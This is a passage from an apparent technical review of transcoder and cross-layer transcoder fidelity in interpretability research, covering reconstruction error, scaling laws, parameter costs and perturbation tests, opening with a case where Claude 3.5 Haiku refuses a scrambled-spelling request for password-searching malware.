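### A scrambled request to Claude 3.5 Haiku

Ameisen and colleagues describe a prompt on which their graph explained almost nothing. A user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku to write malware, an Office macro that searches for passwords, but scrambles the letters and capitalization in much of the request, and the model refuses.

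In the attribution graph, almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens are error nodes. Features related to refusal are active where the model's reply begins, but the graph doesn't show what activated them, because error nodes have no incoming edges.

Their explanation is that the CLT probably predicts the model's activity poorly on this prompt because it is far from typical prompts. This is plausible and easy to test by drawing a graph for the same request in normal spelling. If most of the error nodes lose their influence, the spelling was the main cause. If they don't, the CLT may lack features for this kind of request. Ameisen and colleagues say elsewhere that their dictionaries are too small to have a feature for every concept the model might know. The natural remedy would be more varied training text if the spelling was the cause, or a larger dictionary if features are missing.

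The largest CLT for this model had an average normalised error of 21.7%, and no one could have predicted the failure on this prompt from that average. The failure was visible in the graph because the graph has explicit error nodes. Without those nodes, the graph would have shown refusal features with no visible cause, and a reader might have concluded that the model refuses regardless of what the request contains.

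### The 98.7% figure for agent memory

By contrast, *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* reports near-perfect agreement on a narrow set of prompts. The study divides an AI agent's memory into three operations: writing facts from a conversation into a store, managing the store's entries (adding, updating, deleting or keeping them), and reading from the store to answer questions. For each operation and model size, the researchers compared the original Qwen3 model with its replacement on 50 prompts, at one position per prompt.

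| Model | Top-1 agreement | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 98.7% | 0.0004 |
| Qwen3 4B | 97.3% | 0.0026 |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.3% | 0.0015 |
| Qwen3 14B | 98.7% | 0.0012 |

With 150 prompts per model, 98.7% agreement is 148 matches and 97.3% is 146. A 95% confidence interval for the higher figure runs from about 95% to 99.6%, so the table doesn't show that agreement differs between model sizes.

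A more serious problem is that the description of this test doesn't specify whether the replacement model included error terms or frozen attention. The study's attribution graphs used both. Its interventions also kept the reconstruction errors, because they started from the original MLP output and added the change in a feature's contribution. The local replacement model in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), the paper that accompanied Hanna and Ameisen's release of the Qwen3 transcoders, also includes error terms. If the fidelity test included them, its agreement doesn't measure how faithful the transcoders are.

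The divergence is small enough to suggest that the study may have included error terms. The KL divergence averaged 0.0004 over 150 prompts, which adds up to 0.06, whereas replacing every MLP layer of the single-cell model gave an average of 2.41 nats. Error terms would make the divergence exactly zero in theory, but the study ran in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with two or three significant digits, so rounding could produce small divergences and change the top prediction in a few near-ties.

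Very confident predictions could also explain the low values. If the original model gives a token a probability of 99.9%, an error of 1 in the difference between two logits produces a divergence of only about 0.0005 nats. This explanation is most plausible for the managing step, where the model chooses one of four words, and less plausible for writing and reading, where many continuations are possible.

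The researchers could settle the question by setting all transcoder weights to zero and repeating the test. If agreement stayed near 98.7%, the error terms would be responsible for it. Without this control, poor transcoders could still be the reason the study found no circuits for extracting facts at 0.6B under its main memory framework.

Even without error terms, this figure would not be comparable with the 50% for 18L. The memory test covers only the first content word after a fixed JSON prefix that specifies the kind of answer, while the 18L test used varied text and excluded confident predictions. The memory study also drew its graphs only from prompts that the model had handled correctly, and if the fidelity prompts came from the same pool, the model had handled those correctly too. The study's KL divergence covers only the 100 highest logits, so it leaves out any probability that the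 replacement moves to other tokens.

Testing on memory prompts was still the right choice for a study of memory. If the test measured the transcoders, its results were more relevant to the study's conclusions than a corpus average would have been.

### Chat models, reasoning traces and other shifts

A transcoder can leave its training conditions because the text changes or because the model does. On an unusual text, the MLP layer still computes the same function, but on unfamiliar inputs. In a fine-tuned model, the function has changed too. For a transcoder trained on a base model and used on its chat version, the error on an input $x$ is

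$$\text{TC}(x) - \text{MLP}_{\text{chat}}(x) = \left[\text{TC}(x) - \text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x)\right] + \left[\text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x) - \text{MLP}_{\text{chat}}(x)\right]$$

The left bracket is the transcoder's error on the chat model's activations. The right bracket is the effect of fine-tuning, which researchers can measure without a transcoder by replacing the chat model's MLP layers with the base model's.

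In Hu and colleagues' version of this experiment, replacing the reasoning model's MLP layers with the base model's changed the top prediction at 28.5% of positions. Transcoders that copied the base MLP layers perfectly would give the same result, and real transcoders would probably reduce agreement further by adding their own errors. For this pair of models, base-trained transcoders are therefore a poor substitute for ones trained on the reasoning model. Ordinary chat training may change the MLP layers less, so the figure doesn't necessarily apply to other fine-tuned models.

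In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) tested whether transcoders need chat data. They trained a transcoder for each MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on activations from 10 billion tokens of web text. The activations came from the chat model itself, so only the text differed from the chats and worked solutions they wanted to study. They then trained a second version for one more pass over about a million real conversations.

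They used both versions to draw attribution graphs for individual reasoning steps and trained a classifier to recognise incorrect steps from the shape of the graph. The scores below are the percentage chance that the classifier rates a random incorrect step as more likely to be wrong than a random correct one. Guessing would give 50.

| Reasoning steps | Web text only | With extra chat training |
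|---|---|---|
| True/false expressions | 75.9 | 76.0 |
| Arithmetic expressions | 92.5 | 91.4 |
| GSM8K, school maths problems in words | 70.2 | 72.0 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the extra training brought no consistent or meaningful improvement. They note that this fits an earlier finding by Kissane and colleagues that SAEs trained on a base model can also reconstruct the activations of its instruction-tuned version.

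The classifier results are only indirect evidence about fidelity. The researchers trained a new classifier for each set of graphs, so each classifier could adapt to flaws in the transcoders and might even benefit from them. If incorrect steps tend to contain more unusual text, the transcoders may reconstruct them worse, and the graphs may differ for that reason alone. Reporting FVU and KL divergence separately for correct and incorrect steps would show whether this happens.

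*DifFRACT* provides a more direct measurement, though in an image generator. The inputs to each MLP layer change from one denoising step to the next, so the study gives each transcoder the current step as an extra input. Without it, the transcoders for the text stream had twice the error or needed several times as many active features. Training covered all the steps, so this did not test unfamiliar data. But it does show that using one set of features for several kinds of input can reduce fidelity or require more active features. A language model's transcoder may have a similar problem with prose, code and mathematics, and it receives no label identifying the type of text.

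None of the work above gives a comparable number for programming code, long contexts or languages other than English, though published measurements may exist. Such numbers matter most in studies that compare circuits between domains. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), for example, uses CLTs to study how models process different languages. If a CLT reconstructs English much better than another language, the English graphs will contain more features and fewer errors even if the original network treats both languages alike. A comparison between languages therefore needs the reconstruction error for each one, preferably measured on translations of the same texts.

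### Whether the errors carry structure

For the scrambled request, the reconstruction errors presumably contained much of the information that led to the refusal. Claude 3.5 Haiku evidently recognised that the request was harmful, but almost nothing except error nodes was active on the scrambled tokens. This is evidence against treating reconstruction errors as random noise that only blurs an otherwise accurate picture.

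Some of the more systematic evidence comes from SAEs, so it may not carry over to transcoders. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels and colleagues (2024) could predict only about half of an SAE's error with a linear function of its input activation. They suggest that the predictable half contains features the SAE has not yet learned and that the SAE itself introduces the rest.

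If the same test predicts part of a transcoder's error, the cause might be a missing linear map rather than missing features. A skip transcoder could use its linear map to remove the part of the error that a linear function of the MLP's input predicts.

When researchers change an activation, an SAE's reconstruction errors can also change and carry part of the effect to the output. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) intervened on a model and then tried to reproduce the effect by setting later features to the exact values they had taken after the intervention. With the reconstruction error from before the intervention, the result was wrong by 0.269 logits on average. With the error from after the intervention, the match was exact apart from rounding.

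This shows that errors take part in the computation, but not that they contain recognisable concepts. An SAE's error depends on its input, so changing the input would change the error even if the SAE were just approximating badly. Either way, an attribution graph treats the errors as constants, so it misses any effect that passes through them.

The clearest examples so far of tokens with the largest errors are the outlier tokens at the start of a text and strings unlike the training data. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that dictionaries lack features for rare concepts. If so, errors should also be larger wherever a text mentions a rare concept. Token frequency is only a rough way to test this, because a rare concept can be expressed entirely in common words.

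### Checking a prompt before reading its graph

A researcher can find out fairly quickly whether the transcoders handle a particular prompt well enough:

1. Run the full replacement model on the prompt, with live attention and no error terms. At the position of interest, record the KL divergence, both models' top tokens and the original's confidence.
2. Measure the reconstruction error at every layer and token of the prompt. Compare each value with the errors on ordinary text at the same layer, and mark those above the 95th percentile.
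3. Draw the graph and calculate its replacement and completeness scores before pruning. Compare them with the scores of at least 100 ordinary prompts of similar length, using the same settings.
4. Add up the influence of the error nodes on each token. A replacement score of 0.70 leaves 0.30 for errors. If 20 tokens share that 0.30 evenly, the main paths may still be readable. If 0.25 of it comes from the two words that the explanation is about, the graph can't support the explanation.
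5. Repeat the first four steps on several rewordings that leave the original's answer unchanged. If the scores swing widely, a good result on one wording may be luck.

The graph can still be useful if the first step produces a wrong token. Large errors on the words that matter are a better reason to stop. If those errors occur, rewriting the prompt in more ordinary language may help, as long as the original network still behaves in the way that made the prompt interesting.

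## How fidelity changes with dictionary size, sparsity and model

Two transcoders can differ in fidelity on the same text because one has more features, keeps more of them active, was trained for longer or imitates a model that is easier to imitate. Published results usually differ in several of these ways at once. The largest CLT for 18L has 10 million features, 88 of them active per token, and its replacement model agreed with the original on 50% of prompts. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a smaller, sparser CLT for GPT-2 small, with about 590,000 features, 79 of them active, and a token accuracy of 59%. Its higher score is no evidence that small dictionaries are better, because GPT-2 small is a different model and the 18L test left out every token on which the original was confident.

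### Comparing curves instead of single points

Measuring each method at only one sparsity can't show which method is better. Suppose method A has an FVU of 20% with 50 active features per token, and method B has 15% with 100. If doubling A's active features would lower its FVU to 14%, A is better with 100 active features, but if A's FVU would fall only to 18%, B is better. Sometimes one transcoder has both lower error and fewer active features, but this shows only that it is better than that particular transcoder, which might have done better with other training settings.

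To compare methods fairly, researchers train each one at several sparsity levels, with overlapping ranges of L0, and plot fidelity against L0. They evaluate every transcoder on the same text, using the same rules for excluding tokens and replacing layers. They should also report the total number of features, the share that never activate, the total number of parameters and the number of training tokens. The number of features alone is not enough, because a CLT feature has many more parameters than a PLT feature.

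### The 2025 scaling runs on 18L and Claude 3.5 Haiku

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with 300,000 to 10 million features on 18L, and with 300,000 to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. As the dictionaries grew, reconstruction error fell on both models, while L0 stayed roughly constant on 18L and fell on Haiku. Automated interpretability ratings improved in both series. Replacement and completeness scores also rose with size, quickly at first and then more slowly, although larger CLTs responded slightly less faithfully to perturbations.

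Larger dictionaries were also trained for longer. The number of training steps grew almost in proportion to the number of features, and the largest 18L run used about 3 billion tokens. If the growth had been exactly proportional, the smallest run would have used only about 90 million. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra training. Training a 300,000-feature CLT on 3 billion tokens would show how much.

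The two series also differ in ways unrelated to the size of the original models. The researchers kept the sparsity penalty constant on 18L but raised it for larger dictionaries on Haiku, because L0 would otherwise have increased with dictionary size. The fall in L0 on Haiku was therefore partly their choice. Since fewer active features usually mean a higher error, the Haiku series probably understates how much a larger dictionary helps at fixed sparsity. The largest Haiku CLT also trained on about 16 billion tokens, some of them finetuning data. So the gap between the two models' final errors doesn't measure how much harder it is to reconstruct a larger model.

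### Cross-Layer TopK

Zhuo and colleagues avoid the drifting L0 by fixing the number of active features exactly. As described earlier, Cross-Layer TopK keeps the 360 strongest features for each token across all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base. Each layer has 32,768 features, and the method ranks them as follows:

1. The encoders compute a value $h_i^{\ell}$ for every feature $i$ at every layer $\ell$.
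2. Each feature gets a score, which is its value, if positive, times the length of all its decoder vectors joined together:

$$s_i^{\ell} = \max(h_i^{\ell}, 0)\,\left\|\left[W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell\to\ell};\;\dots;\;W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell\to L}\right]\right\|$$

3. The 360 features with the highest scores keep their values, and all others become zero.

The score favours features that write to many layers. If every decoder vector has length $r$, a feature in layer 1 has 36 of them, with a combined length of $6r$, while a feature in layer 36 has only one, of length $r$. This may be one reason layer 3 receives 13.8 active features per token even though it is fairly easy to reconstruct. Zhuo and colleagues give a similar explanation, that early features can write to all later layers with little extra penalty.

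Training starts with 3,600 active features per token and reduces the number to 360 over the first quarter of the run. An extra loss term asks dead features to reconstruct whatever error remains, which brings some of them back into use. The researchers compared the result with three other CLTs, using 3.2 billion training tokens for each:

| Method | Active features per token | FVU | Replacement | Completeness |
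|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| TopK, 10 per layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The replacement and completeness scores are averages over the same 100 prompts. At equal sparsity, dividing the budget freely lowers FVU by only about half a percentage point but raises the replacement score by 0.04. The path-length formula from the discussion of graph scores gives roughly four steps per path for both methods, so the higher replacement score comes mostly from less error at each step. The CLT's lead over PLTs on 18L, by contrast, came mostly from shorter paths.

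The JumpReLU CLT has the worst FVU but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its extra active features, which give influence more routes through the graph. More active features can also produce more contributions that cancel each other, which might inflate the score too.

JumpReLU's poor FVU may not be typical of the method. Ameisen and colleagues found that JumpReLU with a tanh penalty modestly outperformed the alternatives they tried. Zhuo and colleagues instead used the quadratic penalty from Gemma Scope 2, which becomes weak near its target, so training stalled at 452 active features instead of reaching 360. Their JumpReLU model also had 41.2% dead features, compared with about 3% for the TopK methods. Zhuo and colleagues report that the outcome was sensitive to the penalty's strength. A comparison with a well-tuned tanh version would be more convincing.

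The evidence for Cross-Layer TopK comes from a single model and covers reconstruction and attribution graphs. Zhuo and colleagues didn't measure the KL divergence, loss or top-1 agreement of the full replacement model, so it isn't known whether the method improves output fidelity. It may not, because it takes active features away from the last nine layers, where few later layers remain to correct errors.

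### Changing width and sparsity separately

With L0 fixed, Zhuo and colleagues could vary one quantity at a time. They first trained CLTs with 8,192 to 32,768 features per layer and an average of 10 active in each. They then kept 32,768 features per layer and varied the average number active from 5 to 20. With $m$ as the number of features per layer and $k$ as the average number active per layer, the results followed

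$$\text{FVU} \propto m^{-0.16} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{FVU} \propto k^{-0.13}$$

Doubling the dictionary lowers FVU by about 11% of its value, and doubling the number of active features lowers it by about 9%. An FVU of 27.1% would fall to about 24.2% with the first change or 24.7% with the second. Halving the FVU would take about 76 times as many features in the dictionary, or about 200 times as many active features, if these trends continued that far.

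These slopes also help correct comparisons between dictionaries with different L0. By the second law, Cross-Layer TopK would have an FVU of about 27.9% if it had 289 active features, like BatchTopK, and its advantage over BatchTopK would shrink from 2.0 percentage points to 1.2. If it had 452 active features, like JumpReLU, its FVU would be about 26.3%, and its lead over JumpReLU would grow from 5.1 points to 5.9. If JumpReLU's dead features were equivalent to missing ones, then by the first law they would account for about 2 of those 5.9 points.

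Zhuo and colleagues trained all the models on the same 3.2 billion tokens, because the reconstruction loss had levelled off by then. Unlike in the 18L series, training length therefore doesn't vary with dictionary size. If the largest dictionary was still improving slightly, the true benefit of width is a little greater than the fitted law implies.

Extrapolation is risky because the error may have a floor. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) describes a law that OpenAI researchers fitted to SAEs in one layer of a GPT-4-series model. With $n$ features, $k$ of them active, the reconstruction loss is

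$$L(n,k) = A(k)\,n^{-\alpha(k)} + B(k)$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, and shrinks faster when more features are active. The second term, $B(k)$, is the error that no dictionary of any size can remove at sparsity $k$.

A fourfold range of sizes is too narrow to reveal such a floor. Zhuo and colleagues' law gives FVUs of about 33.8%, 30.2% and 27.1% at 8,192, 16,384 and 32,768 features per layer. A hypothetical law with a floor of 15% can match the first and last values and differ by only 0.2 points at the middle one. At 64 times as many features as the largest CLT, Zhuo and colleagues' law, which has no floor, predicts 14%, while the hypothetical law predicts 18%.

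A larger dictionary also doesn't necessarily contain many more reproducible features. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained TopK transcoders with 32,000 to 1 million features on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, keeping 64 active. They trained each size twice, from different random seeds, and counted the features that closely matched one in the other run. The number rose from 9,800 in the smallest dictionary to 22,000 in the largest, but these features' share of the dictionary fell from 30% to 2%, and their share of all activations fell from 29.6% to 13.7%.

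Short training may be part of the reason. These transcoders trained for 15,000 steps, or roughly 490 million tokens. In the TopK transcoders with 262,000 features, many of the features that didn't match neurons were still close to their random starting directions. Longer training might make more features reproducible. Until someone tests this, a fall in FVU as the dictionary grows is weak evidence that the additional features correspond to anything specific in the original layer.

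### The cost of a cross-layer transcoder

A PLT for $L$ layers needs $L$ decoder matrices, one per layer. In a CLT, the features of layer 1 need $L$ of them, those of layer 2 need $L-1$, and so on down to one for the last layer. The total is

$$L + (L-1) + \dots + 1 = \frac{L(L+1)}{2}$$

Both kinds need $L$ encoder matrices. With the same number of features, a CLT therefore has $(L+3)/4$ times as many parameters as a set of PLTs:

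| Model | MLP layers | Decoder matrices, PLTs | Decoder matrices, CLT | CLT parameters relative to PLTs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18L | 17 | 17 | 153 | 5 times |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 26 | 351 | 7.25 times |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36 | 36 | 666 | 9.75 times |

Zhuo and colleagues' CLT has about 94 billion parameters, although the language model it imitates has only 8 billion. PLTs with the same number of features would have just under 10 billion.

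Training time grows accordingly. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT for Gemma 2 2B with 2 million features and 1 billion training tokens would take about 210 hours on a single H100 GPU. If training time is proportional to the number of parameters, PLTs with as many features would take about 29 hours. For Gemma 2 9B, with 5 million features and 3 billion tokens, they estimate that a CLT would take 3,844 hours.

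So a comparison at equal numbers of features favours the CLT. The replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37 on 18L both come from dictionaries with 10 million features, where the CLT had about five times as many parameters. PLTs with the same number of parameters would have about 50 million features. If PLTs on 18L improved with width as slowly as the CLTs on Qwen3, the extra features would lower their reconstruction error by about 23%.

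Ameisen and colleagues also compared CLTs and PLTs trained with equal compute. CLTs did better on some metrics and about the same on others. They attribute this to CLTs needing far fewer features in total to reach a given level of performance, which makes up for the extra compute each feature requires. They conclude that CLTs use compute at least as efficiently as PLTs, and probably more so, but add that PLTs may suit groups that find them easier to train or can train them with less compute.

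The result could change with the training software. In Anthropic's setup, CLTs and PLTs use each processor's arithmetic capacity equally well, but CLTs send much more data between processors. Anthropic hadn't used code that skips inactive features, which helps CLTs more than PLTs. In principle, such code could cut a CLT's arithmetic by a factor of up to $L/2$. Zhuo and colleagues combined code like this with a different way of dividing the decoder among processors, and reduced the training step time on 128 GPUs from 1.03 to 0.36 seconds.

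Other evidence is mixed on whether the extra parameters are worthwhile. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* describes CLTs as generally sparser at a given reconstruction error, but says they take more compute to train and use more memory. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, CLTs matched or slightly outperformed PLTs when they replaced only the CLS token's outputs, but PLTs did better in the all-token test reported earlier. The researchers preferred CLTs mainly because a CLT exposes each feature's contributions to later layers. With the same number of features, the CLTs needed 3.75 times as many parameters as the PLTs for no clear gain in accuracy.

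Ameisen and colleagues suggest a possible compromise in which all features share one linear map between each pair of layers, instead of each feature having its own decoder vector for every later layer. This might keep most of the benefit with far fewer parameters.

### Three ways to count active units

Equal L0 can also hide differences in cost. A CLT feature that writes to 20 layers counts as one active feature, just like a PLT feature that writes to one. Bushnaq and colleagues faced this problem when they compared PLTs and CLTs with the subcomponents of their own method. They therefore used three counts:

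- **Active units per module.** This is the number of active features per layer for a transcoder, or of active subcomponents per weight matrix.
- **Active units per MLP reconstruction.** This includes every unit that helps to produce one layer's output, so a CLT's features count again at each layer they write to. An MLP layer has two weight matrices in this model, so its subcomponents from both count.
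- **Total active parameters.** This adds up the sizes of all the vectors that belong to active units.

The counts can differ widely. Their four-layer model has 768 numbers in its residual stream and 3,072 neurons per MLP layer. With 16 active units per module, the totals would be:

| Method | Per module | Per MLP reconstruction, average | Active parameters, all four MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|
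| PLTs | 16 | 16 | about 98,000 |
| CLT | 16 | 40 | about 172,000 |
| Subcomponents | 16 | 32 | about 492,000 |

All three are equally sparse by the first count, but by the third, the subcomponents use five times as many parameters as the PLTs, because each subcomponent includes a vector with one entry per neuron. The PLTs would need 80 active features per layer to match that.

Bushnaq and colleagues then replaced all four MLP layers and measured the increase in cross-entropy at different sparsity levels. With each method's standard training loss, the subcomponents gave the smallest increase for a given sparsity under all three ways of counting active units, so this advantage did not depend on which count was used. But it disappeared when they trained the transcoders on the model's output too.

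Their definitions leave out the separate neural network that estimates which subcomponents matter on each token. A transcoder's encoder determines which features are active, but this network's parameters don't belong to any subcomponent. To explain why a subcomponent is active, a researcher would have to understand that network as well, or find another explanation.

For most comparisons between PLTs and CLTs, the most useful counts are the number of active features and the number of active parameters. The first indicates how many features a person has to interpret, and the second indicates how large those features are in total.

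### Open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama

With open suites, researchers can test transcoders for several models using the same code. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured sparsity on the same web text for each model, at a layer two thirds of the way through. The table includes some of their results for PLTs. The last column gives the share of feature activations that come from features closely matching a single neuron.

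| Model | Features per layer | Features per neuron | Active features per token in that layer | Share from neuron-like features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 262,000 | 38 | 45 | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 262,000 | 26 | 47 | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 262,000 | 17 | 47 | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 262,000 | 12 | 41 | 82.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 164,000 | 27 | 19 | 47.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 164,000 | 17 | 35 | 56.1% |
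| Qwen3 8B | 164,000 | 13 | 44 | 56.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 164,000 | 9 | 56 | 57.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 131,000 | 9 | 53 | 59.2% |

The Qwen3 transcoders all have the same width, but the number of active features nearly triples from the smallest model to the largest. If the 14B transcoders had lower error, the extra active features could be the reason. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* describes the Qwen3 transcoders as using ReLU activations, while Shabalin and Piotrowski list them as JumpReLU.

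At similar L0, the Gemma 3 transcoders give a higher KL divergence than those for Llama and Qwen. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute this to the extra normalisation step that Gemma 3 applies after each MLP layer. This step could plausibly make the transcoder's task harder in two ways. It enlarges small outputs, so the transcoder also needs to be accurate on tokens where the MLP layer originally produced very little. It also divides each output by its overall size, so the right contribution from one feature depends on the rest of the layer's output, which a sum of fixed decoder vectors can only approximate.

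However, the model families also differ in their training data and vocabulary, and different groups trained their transcoders. A direct test would use two transcoders for the same Gemma 3 layer. One would predict the output after normalisation, as the released ones do. The other would predict the output before normalisation, and the model would then normalise that prediction itself. Comparing their KL divergences at equal L0 would show how much the normalisation step contributes.

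### Whether any series isolates model size

None of these series isolates the effect of model size on fidelity. The Gemma 3 transcoders come closest, since they have the same width, a similar L0 and the same training method across four model sizes. But larger models have more neurons, so the dictionary has 38 features per neuron in the 1B model and only 12 in the 27B model. Shabalin and Piotrowski think this is why neuron-like features make up more of the dictionary in larger models. If fidelity fell with model size, the cause could be either fewer features per neuron or the model's more complicated computation.

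Differences in depth also complicate comparisons between models. Gemma 3 1B has 26 MLP layers and the 27B model has 62, so replacing all of them introduces errors at more than twice as many layers in the larger model. The larger model could therefore have a higher KL divergence even if each of its transcoders were just as accurate.

There is even less to compare for CLTs. Google's model page *gemma scope 2 4b it* lists transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, but CLTs only for the 270M and 1B models. A likely reason is the computing resources that larger CLTs would need. A CLT for the 27B model with 262,000 features per layer would have about 2.8 trillion parameters.

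The survey *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) reports that, at fixed sparsity, SAEs need more features to reach the same reconstruction error on larger language models. If transcoders behave the same way, transcoders of fixed width should reconstruct larger models less accurately.

Testing this would require two sets of PLTs for one model family, all at the same L0 and trained until their loss levels off. Every transcoder in the first set would have the same number of features, while in the second set the number would grow in proportion to the number of neurons. Researchers could then replace one layer at a time, at the same relative depths in each model, and compare FVU and KL divergence. If fidelity fell with model size only in the first set, increasing the number of features in proportion to the neurons would be enough to compensate. If it fell in both, larger models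 would need a more than proportional increase.

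## Checking that both models respond alike to interventions

Two networks can give the same outputs on every text in a test and still compute them differently. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a test of outputs rates both as equally faithful, even if the readable parts of one correspond to nothing in the other. Comparing every layer's output as well narrows the possibilities but still leaves several. A researcher can learn more by changing something inside both models and comparing the effects.

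### A perfect reconstruction that skips a step

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem on a toy model with hand-set weights. The model has four inputs, each +1 or −1, and works out whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. Its first layer computes

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

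and its second layer computes $i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$. Each pair that differs contributes 1 to the sum, so $i$ is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise.

The researchers trained PLTs and a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, and both reconstructed the two layers perfectly. The second PLT reads $e$ through $h$, as the original layer does. The CLT has no active features in the second layer. Its first-layer features work as a lookup table on $a$ through $d$ and write the value of $i$ directly, so its circuit has one step instead of the original's two.

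An intervention exposes the difference. With $a = c = 1$ and $b = d = -1$, $e$, $g$ and $i$ are all 1. If a researcher sets $e$ to 0 between the layers, $i$ drops to 0 in the original network but stays at 1 in the CLT, where it never depended on $e$.

The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut, because an active feature can write to more layers with little increase in the penalty. In GPT-2 small, the researchers found over three times as many active CLT features in the first layer as in later ones, while PLTs had similar numbers throughout. This is indirect evidence for the explanation, but the Cross-Layer TopK model for Qwen3-8B-Base was most active in the middle layers.

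One objection to the toy case is that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, so the demonstration should include an input on which the CLT fails. Such an input should be easy to find. For example, with $a = 3$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 1$, the original gives $i = 2$, but fitting a lookup table to inputs of ±1 does not ensure that it will give the same output.

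The researchers answered that faithfulness requires more than agreement on new inputs. Two programs can multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication. Someone who only wants the product can ignore the difference. But changing an intermediate result would affect the two programs differently, and suppressing a feature is that kind of change, so anyone who wants to predict its effect has to take the difference into account.

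### A memorised data point

PLTs can also learn the wrong mechanism. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained transcoders to imitate a layer that outputs the absolute value of each input separately. He repeated one data point in the training data, whose first three inputs were 1 and the rest 0. With enough repetition, the transcoder learned a single feature that activated on this point and produced the whole output. The original layer has no such feature. The shortcut is sparser because one active feature replaces three, and Olah found that it appears when repetition and sparsity pressure are high enough together.

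Suppose the memorising feature is $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$ and writes its activation to each of the first three outputs. On the repeated point, all three correctly equal 1. If $x_1$ falls to 0.9, the original changes only its first output, by −0.1, while the transcoder changes all three by −0.1, assuming no other feature becomes active. The two changes have a cosine similarity of 0.58, and the squared error is twice the squared size of the correct change.

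Olah proposes adding a penalty on the difference between the derivatives of the transcoder and those of the MLP layer:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\|_F^2$$

Computing the full matrices would take a lot of compute, but comparing their effects on random vectors gives an estimate with much less. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorising feature, though some other features were still slightly inaccurate. Olah advises against matching the derivatives exactly, because a network in superposition probably has many small derivatives that are side effects of sharing neurons between features. Some of the gap between transcoders' and MLP layers' derivatives in Gemma 3 4B may therefore be harmless. He describes all of this as preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in it.

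### The procedure

Ameisen and colleagues tested whether the local replacement model for 18L responds to perturbations as the original does. The error terms make both models identical before the perturbation, so any later difference comes from how they respond.

1. Build the local replacement model for a prompt, and freeze the original's attention patterns at the same values.
2. Run both models unchanged and record their activations at every layer.
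3. Make the same perturbation at one token position in both models and run them again.
4. Subtract each model's clean activations from its perturbed ones. This gives a change $\Delta^{\ell}$ for the original and $\hat\Delta^{\ell}$ for the replacement at layer $\ell$.
5. Compare the two changes at every later layer by cosine similarity and normalised error, with $\Delta^{\ell}$ as the true value.

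Without the subtraction, almost any replacement would score well. Suppose the perturbation adds a vector perpendicular to the residual stream and 10% as long, and the replacement does not respond to it at all. The two perturbed streams would still have a cosine similarity of 0.995.

If $s$ is the length of the replacement's change divided by the length of the original's, and $\cos$ is the cosine similarity of the two changes, then

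$$\text{normalised error} = 1 + s^2 - 2s\cos$$

A replacement that doesn't respond at all has an error of 1. Anything higher is worse than predicting no change.

### Three kinds of perturbation

The first kind of intervention adds a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream. Ameisen and colleagues note that the replacement model is most sensitive to these directions, so it may react strongly even where the original barely would. The second kind adds a random direction, which may lie mostly in dimensions that the network hardly uses. The third changes the activation of an upstream feature and follows the effect forwards. Ameisen and colleagues consider this kind the closest to what happens on ordinary text, and it is also the closest to the claims that researchers make from attribution graphs.

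The choice of interventions is part of the fidelity claim. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) defines fidelity as agreement under matching interventions, and makes this choice explicit for tests that swap a random share of a model's internal coordinates. Swapping 50% of them tests a much more demanding claim than swapping 10%, which tests fidelity under mild changes. Likewise, good agreement after small upstream changes doesn't establish that a replacement will respond correctly when someone multiplies a feature's activation by −5.

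### Results on 18L

One layer after the perturbation, the two models' changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised error of about 0.4. For the largest CLT, the one-layer similarity was around 0.6 to 0.8 across perturbations and layers. The discrepancies then compounded from layer to layer, as reconstruction errors do in a full replacement. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that predictions are reasonably good a few layers downstream but much worse after many layers.

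The figures for the first layer need a baseline. If the comparison uses the residual stream, the two models will partly agree whatever the transcoders do, because the residual connection carries the perturbation forward in both. Suppose the perturbation changes the original MLP layer's output by a vector at right angles to the perturbation and three quarters as long. A transcoder whose output didn't change at all would still score a cosine similarity of 0.8 and a normalised error of 0.36. Running the same test with all transcoder outputs held constant would show how much the transcoders contribute.

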